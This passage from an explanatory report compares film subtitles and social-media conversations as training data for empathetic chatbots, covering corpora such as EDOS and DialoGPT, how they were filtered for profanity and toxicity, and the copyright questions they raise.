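Cleaning shortened the dialogues to an average of 4.7 turns and 78 tokens. That is about 11 sentences at the corpus's average sentence length, down from 49. Welivita and colleagues dropped dialogues with only one turn left because they were useless for training, which left about 4 million of the original 9 million.

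The researchers also kept at most 100 copies of any utterance, to avoid too much repetition. "I'm so sorry" must be a complete turn far more than 100 times in the subtitles of 140,000 films and episodes, so most copies would be removed, along with the turns after them. The same applies to stock brush-offs such as "Who cares?", so the rule doesn't necessarily make the corpus less kind. But the proportions of common replies in the corpus no longer match those in the films, and a dialogue model learns the corpus's proportions.

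The limit can also remove correctly segmented lines while keeping incorrect ones. If the classifier had divided the excerpt correctly, Ben's "I'm so sorry" would probably have been removed as a surplus copy. The incorrect version, with Anna's words attached, is almost certainly unique, so it stays.

The two papers give different length limits. Welivita and colleagues write that they removed turns of more than 100 characters, not 100 tokens. This would be much stricter, since 100 characters is only about 20 words, and a thoughtful reply to bad news can easily be longer. But one of their sample turns, in which someone explains why a friend organised a concert, has 134 characters, so the limit was probably 100 tokens.

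### Selecting emotional dialogues

Most film dialogue isn't about feelings, so Welivita and colleagues used another classifier to find the dialogues that were. They trained it on EmpatheticDialogues, the conversations that Rashkin and colleagues paid workers to hold. The classifier assigns each sentence to one of 41 categories: 32 emotions, eight purposes such as questioning or consoling, and neutral. They kept the million dialogues it labeled with the highest confidence.

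This classifier correctly labeled 65.88% of test sentences from EmpatheticDialogues. Random guessing among 41 categories would be right about 2% of the time, and many errors are harmless, such as confusing "angry" with "furious". But the test sentences came from the same source as the training examples, so the classifier may have been less accurate on film subtitles.

To label the final dataset, the researchers trained a better classifier on film dialogue itself. Three online workers labelled each of 10,250 dialogues, and at least two of them agreed on 8,913. The researchers then added similar dialogues automatically, for a total of about 14,000. The new classifier also considers the preceding turns. Its accuracy was 65.00%, but this probably overstates how well it did on the whole corpus, because the test dialogues were easy to read, the older classifier had labelled them with high confidence,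 and most workers agreed about them.

The workers could also suggest their own labels, and these included "commanding" and "accusing", as Welivita, Xie and Pu reported in *Fine-grained Emotion and Intent Learning in Movie Dialogues* (2020), an earlier version of the paper. The original list of purposes had no such categories because it came from conversations in which listeners were trying to be kind.

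The finished labels give a rough idea of the tone of EDOS.

| Label | Turns | Share of all turns |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 841,556 | 29.7% |
| Furious, angry or annoyed | 234,913 | 8.3% |
| Caring, sympathizing, consoling or encouraging | 109,165 | 3.9% |

Angry turns are about twice as common as openly caring ones. An angry character isn't necessarily callous and can be furious on a friend's behalf, and about a third of the labels may be wrong. Still, speakers sympathize or console in only 2.0% of turns. Even if all of these turns were replies, they would make up about 3% of the replies in EDOS, compared with 13% of listeners' sentences in the hand-labelled sample from EmpatheticDialogues.

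Selecting dialogues for emotion does not select for kindness, and one version of the procedure seems to select against it. *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* ranked dialogues by "emotionality" instead of confidence, adding up the probabilities of the 32 emotions for each utterance and averaging the totals over the dialogue. Sympathizing and consoling don't count towards this score because they are purposes, not emotions.

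Suppose someone says "I've lost my job" and scores 0.9, and a friend answers "I'm sorry to hear that" and scores 0.1 because the classifier recognises it as sympathizing. The dialogue averages 0.5. If two people scream at each other and both score 0.9, their dialogue averages 0.9, so the method would choose the quarrel first.

These two ways of selecting dialogues may also explain a discrepancy of almost 660,000 turns in the reported size of EDOS. Welivita and colleagues list 3,488,300 turns when they compare it with other datasets, but 2,829,426 in their detailed statistics. Both figures are already in the 2020 version. The larger one exactly matches the number of turns in the million dialogues ranked by emotionality, so the researchers may have copied it from that version of the dataset. Anyone planning to use EDOS can check its size by counting the turns in the public download.

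The selection doesn't appear to have made chatbots more considerate. In *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents*, online workers rated replies from several versions of MEED2 as good, okay or bad, depending on whether the replies were emotionally appropriate. The table shows the results for conversations from the emotional film dialogues.

| Training | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Other film dialogues only | 30.7% | 36.4% |
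| Other film dialogues, then emotional film dialogues | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| Other film dialogues, then EmpatheticDialogues | 35.4% | 33.7% |

Fine-tuning on a million emotional film dialogues made the replies slightly worse, even though the test conversations came from the same collection. Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues, a much smaller paid collection, helped. The researchers suggest that the film-dialogue model did worse because it asked fewer questions, which are a safe response to almost anything, so its replies weren't necessarily more callous. Still, a developer who wanted warmer replies would have gained more from EmpatheticDialogues.

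### Giving doubtful pairs less influence

Instead of deciding whether to keep or delete each pair, a developer can let the more reliable ones count for more. Lison and Bibauw trained a program to give every context–reply pair a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplied the model's error on each pair by its weight:

total error = weight 1 × error 1 + weight 2 × error 2 + …

If the false reply about smoking had a weight of 0.2, it would influence the model one fifth as much as a pair with a weight of 1. A doubtful pair can still teach the model some English without teaching it much about how to reply.

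The program needed examples of good pairs. Lison and Bibauw matched subtitles with scripts for 1,069 films and 6,398 television episodes to find out who was speaking. They kept pairs in which the speaker changed, only two people were talking, and neither text contained a character's name or a very rare word. This left 95,624 pairs, about 0.1% of the English corpus they used. That is too few to train a good chatbot from scratch, but enough to serve as examples of proper replies.

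In tests of the method, retrieval models had to pick the real reply to a question from ten candidates. With weighting, the model's success rate rose from 44% to 47% on the Cornell film scripts and from 52% to 56% on stage plays. It replied to General Ripper's question about his voice with "Yes, sir. I'm Gideon," which answers the question but uses a name from another film.

Human judges barely noticed the improvement. Their average rating for how well replies fitted the conversation rose from 2.97 to 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 5, a difference that could be due to chance. The judges often disagreed with one another, perhaps because film dialogue is hard to follow without the film.

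Lison and Bibauw chose their good examples for coherence, not kindness. A developer could use their method with kind replies as the good examples, which would reduce the influence of callous replies without deleting them. The developer would first have to find several thousand kind replies labelled with the correct speakers.

### Removing swearing from subtitles

Developers who chose film dialogue still had to remove bad language. Welivita and colleagues write that they took steps to remove profanity from the replies in EDOS, but they do not describe those steps. They still warn that a chatbot trained directly on the dataset might produce inappropriate or biased replies to some emotional messages, and mention Microsoft's Tay as an example of what can go wrong.

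One dialogue found while expanding the labelled examples shows why filtering replies for profanity isn't enough. A character tells another to stay away, using two swear words, and the other answers, "You're disgusting." A filter that checks only replies would keep this pair, because the swearing is in the context and the reply, though contemptuous, contains no profanity.

A team at Heriot-Watt University tried stricter filters when building Alana, their entry for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which customers talk to chatbots and rate them (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017, *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue*). They wanted film lines for a retrieval model, but the competition's rules restricted profanity, so they first filtered it out of OpenSubtitles.

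They found that word lists missed too much, because whether a phrase is profane often depends on the context. So they tried keeping only films rated "G" in the United States or "U" in Britain, meaning suitable for general audiences. With this method, a developer doesn't have to judge each line, since the film's examiners have already considered the language in context.

However, the developer then loses every line of the other films. By von Boguszewski and colleagues' count, about four in five lines were inoffensive even in *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Many of the remaining films are for children, and these rarely discuss divorce, debt or illness in the ways a chatbot for adults might need to.

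Age ratings are a better guide to obscenity than to callousness, because examiners look mainly for things like swearing, sex and violence. For example, Cinderella's stepmother and stepsisters humiliate her throughout a story that most people consider suitable for small children.

Names were also a problem, because a chatbot that uses film lines may call the user Frank or mention a town that nobody has brought up. Papaioannou and colleagues used a program that recognises names of people, places and organisations, and dropped every pair with a name in the reply. This probably removed some of the warmer replies, since people often use a name when they comfort someone. If Ben had said "I'm so sorry, Anna", the filter would have deleted his reply.

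Lison and Bibauw took a less wasteful approach for the models they trained, replacing each person's name with a numbered tag so the model could learn from the sentence without learning the name. This works less well for a retrieval model that shows users the original lines, because something has to replace the tag.

Filtering left Papaioannou and colleagues with much smaller datasets, which made it less practical to train a generative model on them. The Cornell scripts were also too small for their purposes. The final version of Alana didn't use film lines.

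The team had more success in early experiments with social media. A generative model trained on tweets was interesting and mostly grammatical, but it was often offensive and tended to bring up politics. The team then switched to about 21,000 small-talk exchanges from Reddit that had already been filtered for profanity. This produced a casual conversation bot, apparently the same one that Cercas Curry and Rieser later found could sound flirtatious. The team ran out of time to include it in the competition.

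## What is lost by using film dialogue

Screenwriters invent their characters' conversations, so a chatbot that learns from films may not learn how ordinary people talk. Welivita and colleagues argue that films are still a good model. They quote claims that screenwriters "mine everyday discourse" to sound authentic and that audiences borrow from films in their own speech.

### How closely films resemble conversation

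Both claims are remarks by Howie Giles, a communication specialist, in Ball's 2011 *Nature* news story *How Movie Dialogue Mirrors Our Unconscious Mimicry*. Giles was explaining why the result of Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee's study of small words in film scripts was unsurprising, and he gave no measurements. Ball describes film dialogue as a "stylized, carefully polished version of real speech". The study also used Twitter to represent real life, so this defence of films relies on a study that treated tweets as the more natural conversation.

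In *Television dialogue and natural conversation*, Quaglio compared transcripts of the American comedy *Friends* with recorded American conversations, covering close to 100 linguistic features according to the book *Television Dialogue*. *Friends* shared the core features of face-to-face conversation, and Quaglio considered it accurate enough for teaching English. But its characters used more emotional language and less vague language than real speakers. *SO WEIRD SO COOL SO INNOVATIVE* examines words that strengthen an adjective, such as "really", "very" and "so". *Friends* used them at almost the same rate that studies of contemporary English had found.

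Subtitles raise a further question, since subtitlers shorten what the actors say. Levshina, in *Online film subtitles as a corpus*, compared 57 subtitle files with conversations, broadcasts, fiction and newspapers. For each pair of sources, Levshina calculated how closely the frequencies of words matched, then did the same for three-word sequences. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. These are the results for films originally in English:

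| Compared with | Single words | Three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| British conversations | 0.947 | 0.696 |
| American conversations | 0.927 | 0.685 |
| American broadcasts | 0.880 | 0.578 |
| American fiction | 0.821 | 0.446 |
| British newspapers | 0.635 | 0.099 |

Subtitles resembled informal conversation more than anything else in the comparison. This supports Welivita and colleagues, although very common words such as "you" and "the" strongly influence the single-word figures. The match is noticeably weaker for three-word sequences, which better reflect how people put sentences together.

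Translated subtitles were almost as close to British conversation, at 0.936 for French films and 0.930 for films in other languages. They may still lose some affectionate language. "Honey" appeared 81 times in the subtitles of 23 English-language films but only 5 times in those of 20 French films. The English sample was about twice the size, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

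### What film characters say more and less often

Levshina also looked for expressions that were much more common in subtitles than in conversations, or the reverse. The table shows how many times each appeared. The subtitle sample was about 45% larger than the conversation sample, so small differences in the counts mean little.

| Expression | Subtitles | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| promise | 94 | 3 |
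| kill | 266 | 21 |
| I'm sorry | 216 | 27 |
| I love you | 99 | 13 |
| mm | 35 | 1,442 |
| and I said | 2 | 121 |

Film characters apologise and declare their love far more often than people do in recorded conversations. A developer who wants a chatbot to express feelings might welcome this. But "bitch" and "damn" were among the hundred words most typical of subtitles, so films have more of at least some swearing than everyday talk does, even if they have less than Twitter.

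Real speakers say "mm" and "yeah" to show that they are listening, and soften their statements with phrases such as "I suppose" and "it's just". Subtitlers cut some of these words. Levshina cites a Woody Allen film whose Spanish subtitles left out as much as 40% of the dialogue. But other researchers have found fewer such words in full transcripts of films and television than in real conversation, so subtitlers are only partly responsible for the shortage. A model that rarely encounters softening phrases may sound blunt when it disagrees.

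The phrase "and I said" is rare in film dialogue, which may matter more for an empathetic chatbot. People often tell each other what happened at work or what their sister said on the phone. Films usually show such events, so the characters have less need to describe them. Film dialogue therefore contains relatively few examples of how to respond when someone describes a past event, as a chatbot user might describe failing a driving test.

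Films also contain a lot of conflict because, as Serban and colleagues point out, scripts have to be dramatic. If two brothers fall out in the first scene and one apologises warmly in the second, the writer needs another problem to keep the film going. Delaying the apology keeps the audience watching but fills the script with accusations and evasions. The corpus then contains many hostile replies for each reconciliation, in addition to the violence and prejudice that researchers have counted in films.

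Even questions can be part of a conflict. Levshina found that subtitles contain many questions such as "What are you doing?", which mostly express a reaction to the other person's behaviour. These questions can look like interest on paper even when the speaker is accusing someone.

This weakens another argument for the realism of EDOS, the collection of a million emotional film dialogues. Welivita and colleagues compared its labels with those of EmpatheticDialogues, the paid workers' conversations. Questioning was the most common label in both. They also calculated a KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They took the result, 0.2447, as a sign of considerable similarity. In both collections, emotional remarks often led to questions, and emotions tended to calm down as conversations went on.

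But the label "questioning" doesn't distinguish a sympathetic question from an accusation. The classifier that selected the film dialogues was also trained on EmpatheticDialogues, so it probably favoured dialogues that resembled the workers' conversations. Without the same figure for tweets or Reddit threads, it is hard to tell whether 0.2447 is particularly low.

### A large gap in perplexity

Welivita and colleagues also measured how well models trained on film dialogue predict the workers' conversations. *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* reports the same experiment with an additional model that was never trained on films. All four models in the table have the same design. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

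| Training | Tested on film dialogue | Tested on workers' conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 24.8 | 564.6 |
| Film dialogue, then emotional film dialogue | 26.9 | 452.6 |
| Film dialogue, then EmpatheticDialogues | 88.9 | 19.3 |
| EmpatheticDialogues only | 793.9 | 35.8 |

Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues reduced the film-trained model's perplexity on the workers' conversations from 564.6 to 19.3. The fine-tuned model therefore gave the workers' words a probability about 29 times as high per token, on average.

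Subject matter doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. Fine-tuning the film-trained model on a million emotional film dialogues reduced its perplexity only from 564.6 to 452.6. If the model had scored poorly mainly because most film scenes aren't about feelings, these dialogues should have helped much more.

Some of the gap may come from formatting. A sample from the subtitles contains "won 't", with a space before the apostrophe, while a sample from the workers' conversations has sentences that start with lowercase letters. Spelling or punctuation that differs from what a model predicts raises its perplexity, even if the model predicts the meaning well. Neither paper reports how much of the gap would remain if both collections used the same format.

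The figures do not show that film dialogue is worse than conversation in general. The model trained only on EmpatheticDialogues also did poorly on films, with a perplexity of 793.9, although it was trained on only about 20,000 conversations and the film model on millions. The figures also do not show that film dialogue is further from empathetic conversation than social media is, because neither paper tested a model trained on tweets or Reddit in this way.

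Training on films first improved the final perplexity on the workers' conversations from 35.8 to 19.3, presumably because the model learned things about English from film dialogue that it could not learn from the small paid collection. So the result is a reason to train on more than film dialogue, not to avoid it.

Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether replies are kind, or even good. The online workers' ratings of MEED2's replies in *Empathetic Dialog Generation with Fine-Grained Intents* are more useful for that. The first two rows use conversations from EmpatheticDialogues.

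| Test conversations | Training | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' | Film dialogue | 18.6% | 50.5% |
| Workers' | Film dialogue, then EmpatheticDialogues | 48.9% | 20.8% |
| Film | Film dialogue | 31.7% | 36.8% |
| Film | Film dialogue, then EmpatheticDialogues | 35.1% | 33.6% |

Raters noticed the mismatch too, and judged about half of the film-only model's replies to the paid workers to be bad. More surprisingly, they slightly preferred the fine-tuned model's replies in film conversations, even though fine-tuning had nearly quadrupled MEED2's perplexity on films, from 22.0 to 84.3. The model had become worse at predicting what film characters would say next, but raters evidently did not always prefer the replies those characters would give.

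The remedy is also quick once someone has collected the conversations. Training MEED2 on film dialogue took about 181 hours, while fine-tuning it on EmpatheticDialogues took 20 minutes.

### Missing scenes and speakers

A film audience knows what is on the screen and what happened in earlier scenes, but the text of a conversation usually leaves this out. Serban and colleagues say this makes learning harder because the reply depends on information that isn't in the text. The missing context can also make a reply look callous for no reason.

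Suppose that one character says, "My father died last night." In most films, the others offer sympathy. In a few, the father was a tyrant who terrorised both characters, and the answer is "Good." The model receives the same words in every case, so it learns an average over the possible scenes:

p(reply | words) = sum over scenes of p(scene | words) × p(reply | words, scene)

If the father is a tyrant in 20% of these scenes, and the answer in such scenes is "Good" 30% of the time, the model learns to give "Good" a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A chatbot that samples its replies from the learned probabilities would say "Good" to about six in every hundred bereaved users, even though nobody in the films said anything callous to a person in mourning.

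Some film scripts partly solve this problem because they describe the context of the dialogue, which subtitle files don't. Serban and colleagues describe Movie-DiC, a corpus of about 130,000 dialogues from film scripts that includes these descriptions. A developer could give the model the descriptions along with the dialogue, so that it could learn to connect "Good" with tyrants.

Subtitle files usually don't name the speakers either. This causes the segmentation errors described earlier and also leaves the model with no consistent identity. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015; not the Li who led the work on DailyDialog) trained a model on 20 million pairs from OpenSubtitles in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. When asked its name, the model gave "My name is Robert" and "My name is John" among its possible answers. When asked its age, it offered twenty-five,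 five and eight. Each of these names and ages would be a reasonable answer from some character.

Training on Twitter doesn't by itself prevent inconsistent answers. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) shows examples from a model trained on 25 million Twitter conversations. It proposes representing each speaker with a list of numbers, which the model uses when it composes that speaker's replies. Learning these numbers requires knowing who said what. Tweets come with an account name and scripts with a character's name, so the method suits both better than subtitles.

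Some developers who train models on subtitles don't trust them enough to use them for testing. Li, Galley and colleagues trained on subtitles but took their test conversations from scripts that name the speakers. *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (2018) describes the same choice, with test conversations from the Cornell scripts.

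### Dull and puzzling replies

The most common complaint about subtitle-trained models is that they are boring, rather than rude. Csaky and Recski describe one that answered "sure" to a message that listed green, black and scented teas and asked if there were any others. In the experiment by Li, Galley and colleagues, the model's top answer was "I don't know" when asked what it was doing, its name or its age. Another highly ranked answer to "What are you doing?" was "Get out of here", which would be funny in some films but hurtful to a lonely user.

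The phrase "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle data, which is a lot for a single phrase. It also fits almost any question, so a search for the most probable reply tends to return it instead of a more specific answer.

Li, Galley and colleagues changed how the program chooses. Instead of looking only at how probable a reply is after the user's message, they subtracted a penalty for how probable it is in general:

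score = log p(reply | message) − λ × log p(reply)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose someone mentions an exam, and the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.03 after this message and 0.02 in general, while "Which exam was it?" has probabilities of 0.004 and 0.0001. The ordinary method picks "I don't know". When λ is 1, the score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for "I don't know" and 40 for the question, so the program asks about the exam.

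The penalty also discouraged fluent English, so the researchers applied it only to the first few words of a reply. They measured variety by dividing the number of different two-word sequences in the replies by the total number of words. For subtitles, this ratio rose from 0.0136 to 0.066.

Before any correction, the same kind of model trained on 23 million Twitter conversations scored 0.107, almost eight times the subtitle-trained model's score. Each test used about 2,000 conversations, but the conversations were different, and the researchers had partly selected the Twitter ones for being interesting. They also treated every subtitle line as a separate turn. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that subtitles used in this simple way produce duller chatbots than tweets do.

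Film scripts may work better than subtitles. *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models* (2019) reports very generic replies from models trained on OpenSubtitles and the most varied replies from models trained only on the Cornell scripts. However, it attributes some of this variety to overfitting, in which a model trains for so long that it starts to memorise its examples. The paper also includes no human ratings, and a memorised film line can be interesting without answering the user.

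Csaky and Recski tested whether other fiction would be less of a problem. They collected 14.8 million utterances from old books, then trained models on equal amounts of book dialogue and subtitles. On everyday conversations from DailyDialog, the replies of a model trained from scratch on books averaged 7.5 words, while those of the subtitle model averaged 4.8. On the same measure of variety, the book model scored 0.110 and the subtitle model 0.002.

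The books also did better on almost every other measure, including how closely the replies resembled the real ones. Since both sources are mostly fiction, the poor quality of the subtitle data seems to be a large part of the problem. Quotation marks and paragraph breaks made it easier to separate speakers in the books. Csaky and Recski checked 100 pairs of utterances by hand and found no errors in 89 of them.

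In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had already trained on web text, the version trained on subtitles produced slightly more varied output than the version trained on books (0.249 compared with 0.226). The book-trained version still did better on most other measures. A developer who starts with a capable language model may therefore have less reason to worry about dullness.

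More varied replies aren't necessarily more suitable. In the experiment by Welivita and colleagues, the film-trained model gave the paid workers more varied replies than the version fine-tuned on EmpatheticDialogues did. But its replies were less similar in meaning to the listeners' real ones, scoring 0.178 against the fine-tuned version's 0.316.

The published samples show the difference. In one film, a character says that most people couldn't tell a venomous reptile from a garden worm. A model trained only on subtitles answered that it didn't know what they were talking about, while MEED2 fine-tuned on the workers' conversations said that it hated snakes and asked what kind it was. When a presenter in another film looked forward to the second half of a show, the subtitle-trained model answered, "The second half will bring the second half will be the second half."

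Models trained on dialogue from books can give cold replies too. Csaky and Recski tested one of their models on a conversation in which someone says their father died before he could teach them to drive. The model answered, "but you're not a boy any more," which is cold but not obscene.

### The faults of tweets and threads

Social media has its own faults besides abuse. Serban and colleagues describe an enormous number of typing errors, slang words and abbreviations in Twitter conversations, along with hashtags that would look odd in most other places. Some users also describe imaginary actions, such as waving goodbye, as if writing stage directions.

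Twitter habits such as hashtags and abbreviations are a problem only if the chatbot will be used somewhere other than Twitter. A program can remove hashtags and replace common abbreviations, but it can't reconstruct a film scene from the dialogue, so in this respect the faults of tweets are easier to fix.

Tweets can lack context too. People often refer to recent news without explaining it, so the text alone may not show why they are pleased or angry. A reply of "about time" might refer to a politician's resignation or to a new season of a television series. Serban and colleagues suggest that a chatbot would need an outside source of information to follow such conversations. Newspapers could be that source for public events, but they don't report what a fictional character did in the previous scene.

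Multiple speakers are a bigger problem in film subtitles than in Reddit threads. A scene with four characters can have as many people in the conversation as a thread, and subtitles, unlike Reddit, don't show who is answering whom.

Films do cover a wider range of situations than public forums. Serban and colleagues note that film characters have many different relationships and talk in many different places. Film dialogue has plenty of conversations between doctors and frightened patients, or between married couples at breakfast, which are rare on public forums. However, the film versions may be more dramatic than most real conversations of the same kind.

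Threads and tweets are better than subtitles for learning how one person's words relate to another's, because a developer knows who replied to whom. Subtitles have cleaner spelling and cover more settings, but these advantages don't outweigh the uncertainty about who is speaking for a chatbot meant to respond to people's feelings.

### Copyright and permission

Both sources carry legal risk. Welivita and colleagues describe OpenSubtitles as publicly available and say that the collection containing it "is delivered as an open content package". But a subtitle file copies or translates dialogue that usually belongs to a film's writers or producers. The person who uploads the file rarely owns that dialogue and so can't give others permission to use it. The same applies to scripts that fans post online.

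Training AI systems on subtitles is widespread. In November 2024, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that companies including Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia had trained AI systems on a collection of OpenSubtitles files. The collection covered more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes.

In the United States, developers usually defend such training as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. A federal judge accepted this defence in June 2025 for Anthropic's training on books, but ruled that it did not cover the pirated copies the company had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The ruling concerned books and does not bind other courts, but it suggests that developers should consider how a subtitle collection was put together as well as how they train on it.

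Social-media users generally own the copyright in what they write, but the site controls access to it. Reddit sells that access. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay about $60 million a year for Reddit's content, and OpenAI announced an agreement with Reddit that May. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, accusing it of taking users' posts without permission. The claims included breach of Reddit's user agreement but not copyright infringement. In October 2025, Reddit sued the search company Perplexity and three companies that it accused of collecting its data through Google's search results.

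In June 2025, X also changed its developer agreement to forbid outside developers from using its posts to train or fine-tune large general-purpose AI models. Its terms for ordinary users allow X to train its own AI on what they post. Such terms change often, so a developer has to check the versions in force when collecting the data. An old copy of a Twitter corpus doesn't necessarily come with permission to use it.

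Buying scripts can solve part of the problem. Serban and colleagues list about 1,500 film scripts that are for sale, but paying to read a script does not automatically include the right to train on it. Csaky and Recski avoided the issue by removing every copyrighted book from their collection. The remaining dialogue was legally safer but often a century old, which helps explain why one of their models answered a chat message with "very well. it's a bargain."

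## Filtering social-media conversations

Threads and tweets show who answered whom, so a developer may prefer to keep them and remove the worst messages before training. The coarsest method is to drop whole forums. Finer methods drop single messages that contain a listed word or that a classifier flags. A developer can also drop everything by users who often post offensive messages. Reddit suits all four methods because each comment comes with a forum and a username.

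### Choosing forums

Choosing forums takes little work because nobody has to score individual messages. Abuse varies widely between forums, as the counts for forums about AI showed, so a developer can drop the worst forums or seek out the kindest. This addresses callousness more directly than a list of banned words does.

*Towards Persona-Based Empathetic Conversational Models* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a corpus built from two such forums. Users of r/happy share good news, while users of r/offmychest write about deeply emotional things they can't tell people they know. To check how kind the comments were, three annotators rated 100 conversations from each forum, shuffled with 100 from r/CasualConversation as a control.

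| Forum | Empathy (0 to 1) | Sentiment (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| r/happy | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| r/offmychest | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| r/CasualConversation | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The annotators judged roughly 73 of the 100 conversations from r/happy empathetic, compared with roughly 25 from the control group. Both forums scored significantly higher than the control group (p < 0.001). The annotators agreed fairly well about empathy, with an agreement score of 0.62 out of 1.

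The result for r/offmychest is more useful to someone worried about callousness, because users there mostly post bad news. In one conversation, a user fears becoming depressed again, and a commenter who feels the same way offers to talk. Rashkin and colleagues avoided public posts partly because people share their most painful feelings in private, though an anonymous forum seems to be a partial exception.

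A low empathy score doesn't mean that a forum is callous. Someone who answers a question about pizza toppings has little reason to show empathy, and Zhong and colleagues did not count callous replies. Despite r/CasualConversation's low score, people rated chatbots trained on it as more empathetic than those trained on film scripts. If a fairly neutral forum can do better than films, these two forums might do better still, though nobody appears to have compared them with films.

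The corpus has about 355,000 conversations, over four times as many as EmpatheticDialogues counted the same way, but all of Reddit yields about two thousand times more than the corpus. The corpus has plenty of data for fine-tuning but not enough to train a fluent chatbot from scratch. It includes only posts of up to 90 words and comments of up to 30, which excludes about three quarters of the posts on r/offmychest and about four in ten comments. Many of the most detailed stories and replies are therefore missing.

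Consent is also a concern. These users were confiding things they couldn't tell their friends, and the corpus stores up to 100 sentences about each commenter, taken from the rest of their Reddit history. A developer might reasonably hesitate to train a commercial product on this data.

### DialoGPT's word list

Microsoft's DialoGPT often agreed with offensive comments even though its developers had filtered its training data by forum and by phrase. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) started with Reddit discussions from 2005 to 2017 and treated each path from a post down to a final comment as one conversation. They left out many forums that were likely to contain offensive content, then removed every conversation whose reply matched a phrase on a large blocklist.

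The researchers also filtered for quality. For example, they removed conversations with web links, replies that probably weren't in English, and anything longer than 200 words in total. They also removed very bland replies, which made up about 1% of the data. They don't report how much the blocklist or the choice of forums removed. The final dataset had 147,116,725 conversations containing 1.8 billion words.

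The blocklist worked as intended. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had several chatbots reply to 2,000 Reddit conversations and checked the replies with a word list and a classifier. A listed word appeared in 0.1% of DialoGPT's replies, compared with 8.8% of those written by Reddit users.

The classifier, however, flagged 21.4% of DialoGPT's replies (19.9% according to the paper's text) and 16.5% of the users' replies. By this measure, DialoGPT produced rude replies more often than Reddit users did, even though it was trained on cleaned Reddit conversations. DialoGPT's rate depends on how it generates replies, and fell to 10.0% when the researchers required at least 20 tokens per reply. Even then, the classifier flagged 50 times as many replies as the word list did.

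In one conversation, for example, a person says they make fun of old people because "they are gross", and DialoGPT answers, "They are gross." A blocklist can't catch this reply unless it bans the word "gross", which would also remove a lot of harmless talk about food.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues released DialoGPT but withheld the program that turns its probabilities into replies, "owing to occasional toxic outputs". Microsoft explains on the project's code page that the model sometimes gave moderately toxic or inappropriate replies "even with properly filtered Reddit dataset". People could apply for access to a demonstration with extra controls on toxicity.

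Withholding the program made little practical difference because a competent programmer can quickly write a replacement. By January 2020, about two months after the paper appeared, the code page linked to several replacements by outsiders. The project page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), mentions a ten-line one from Hugging Face. It also leaves users responsible for how they generate replies, so anyone who built a chatbot with the model had to provide their own protection against abuse.

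### Flagged messages and frequent offenders

A classifier can flag an insult that contains no listed word, so it should be able to remove more abuse than a blocklist. Xu, Ju and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, tested this with three models of the same design. They trained the first on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit. For the second, they removed every example in which the classifier flagged either the context or the reply. For the third, they removed everything by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged.

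The models then replied to Reddit conversations. The last column shows their results after further training on conversations between paid workers, including those in EmpatheticDialogues.

| Training data | Share of Reddit kept | Replies with a listed word | Replies flagged by classifier | Flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 4.3% | 15.9% | not reported |
| Frequent offenders removed | 30% | 1.8% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
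| Flagged messages removed | 70% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 6.8% |

Removing flagged messages before fine-tuning cut the share of flagged replies by almost two thirds. Removing frequent offenders cut it by less than a third, even though it discarded more than twice as much text. Xu, Ju and colleagues conclude that many people who are not generally toxic sometimes write toxic comments.

If the classifier flags 110 of a user's 1,000 comments, or 11%, all 110 stay in the corpus. If it flags 130 of another user's 1,000 comments, the developer loses all 1,000, including the 870 unflagged ones. A single flagged comment can also exclude someone who rarely posts, since one out of five is already 20%.

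The 12% limit was probably too low for this classifier. Another classifier flagged 16.5% of Reddit users' replies, and if this one flagged a similar share of comments, the average user would have been over the limit. A higher limit would keep more text and might suit forums where a few people write most of the abuse, as seemed to be the case in the discussions of health. The researchers also suggest using both filters together, but they did not try it.

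After fine-tuning, the two filtered models had almost equal shares of flagged replies, 6.4% and 6.8%. The difference is about eight replies in 2,000 and could easily be chance. It is hard to tell how much of filtering's benefit survived, because the researchers don't report results for an unfiltered model of the same size after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone reduced a larger unfiltered model's flagged share from 19.3% to 10.0%, so filtering probably still helped, but by less than the first results suggest.

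The classifier may also make the filtered models look better than they are. A model trained only on messages that one classifier accepts will tend to write messages that similar classifiers accept, whether or not people would find them kinder.

### How much useful text is lost

*Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* warns that removing toxic comments may leave too little data for realistic replies. This is a fair concern about a small corpus, but Reddit is large enough that a developer can discard most of its comments. Even 30% of 1.5 billion examples is 450 million, more than the 317 million pairs in the English subtitle collection. The filtered models' replies also overlapped with real ones slightly more than the unfiltered model's did (0.157 and 0.154, compared with 0.153).

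Which conversations a filter removes matters more than how many. If someone writes "Shit, my dog died" and a stranger answers "I'm so sorry," a filter that checks the context as well as the reply may delete the exchange because of the first word. People often swear when they are upset, so the filter could remove many of the conversations that would teach a chatbot to comfort them.

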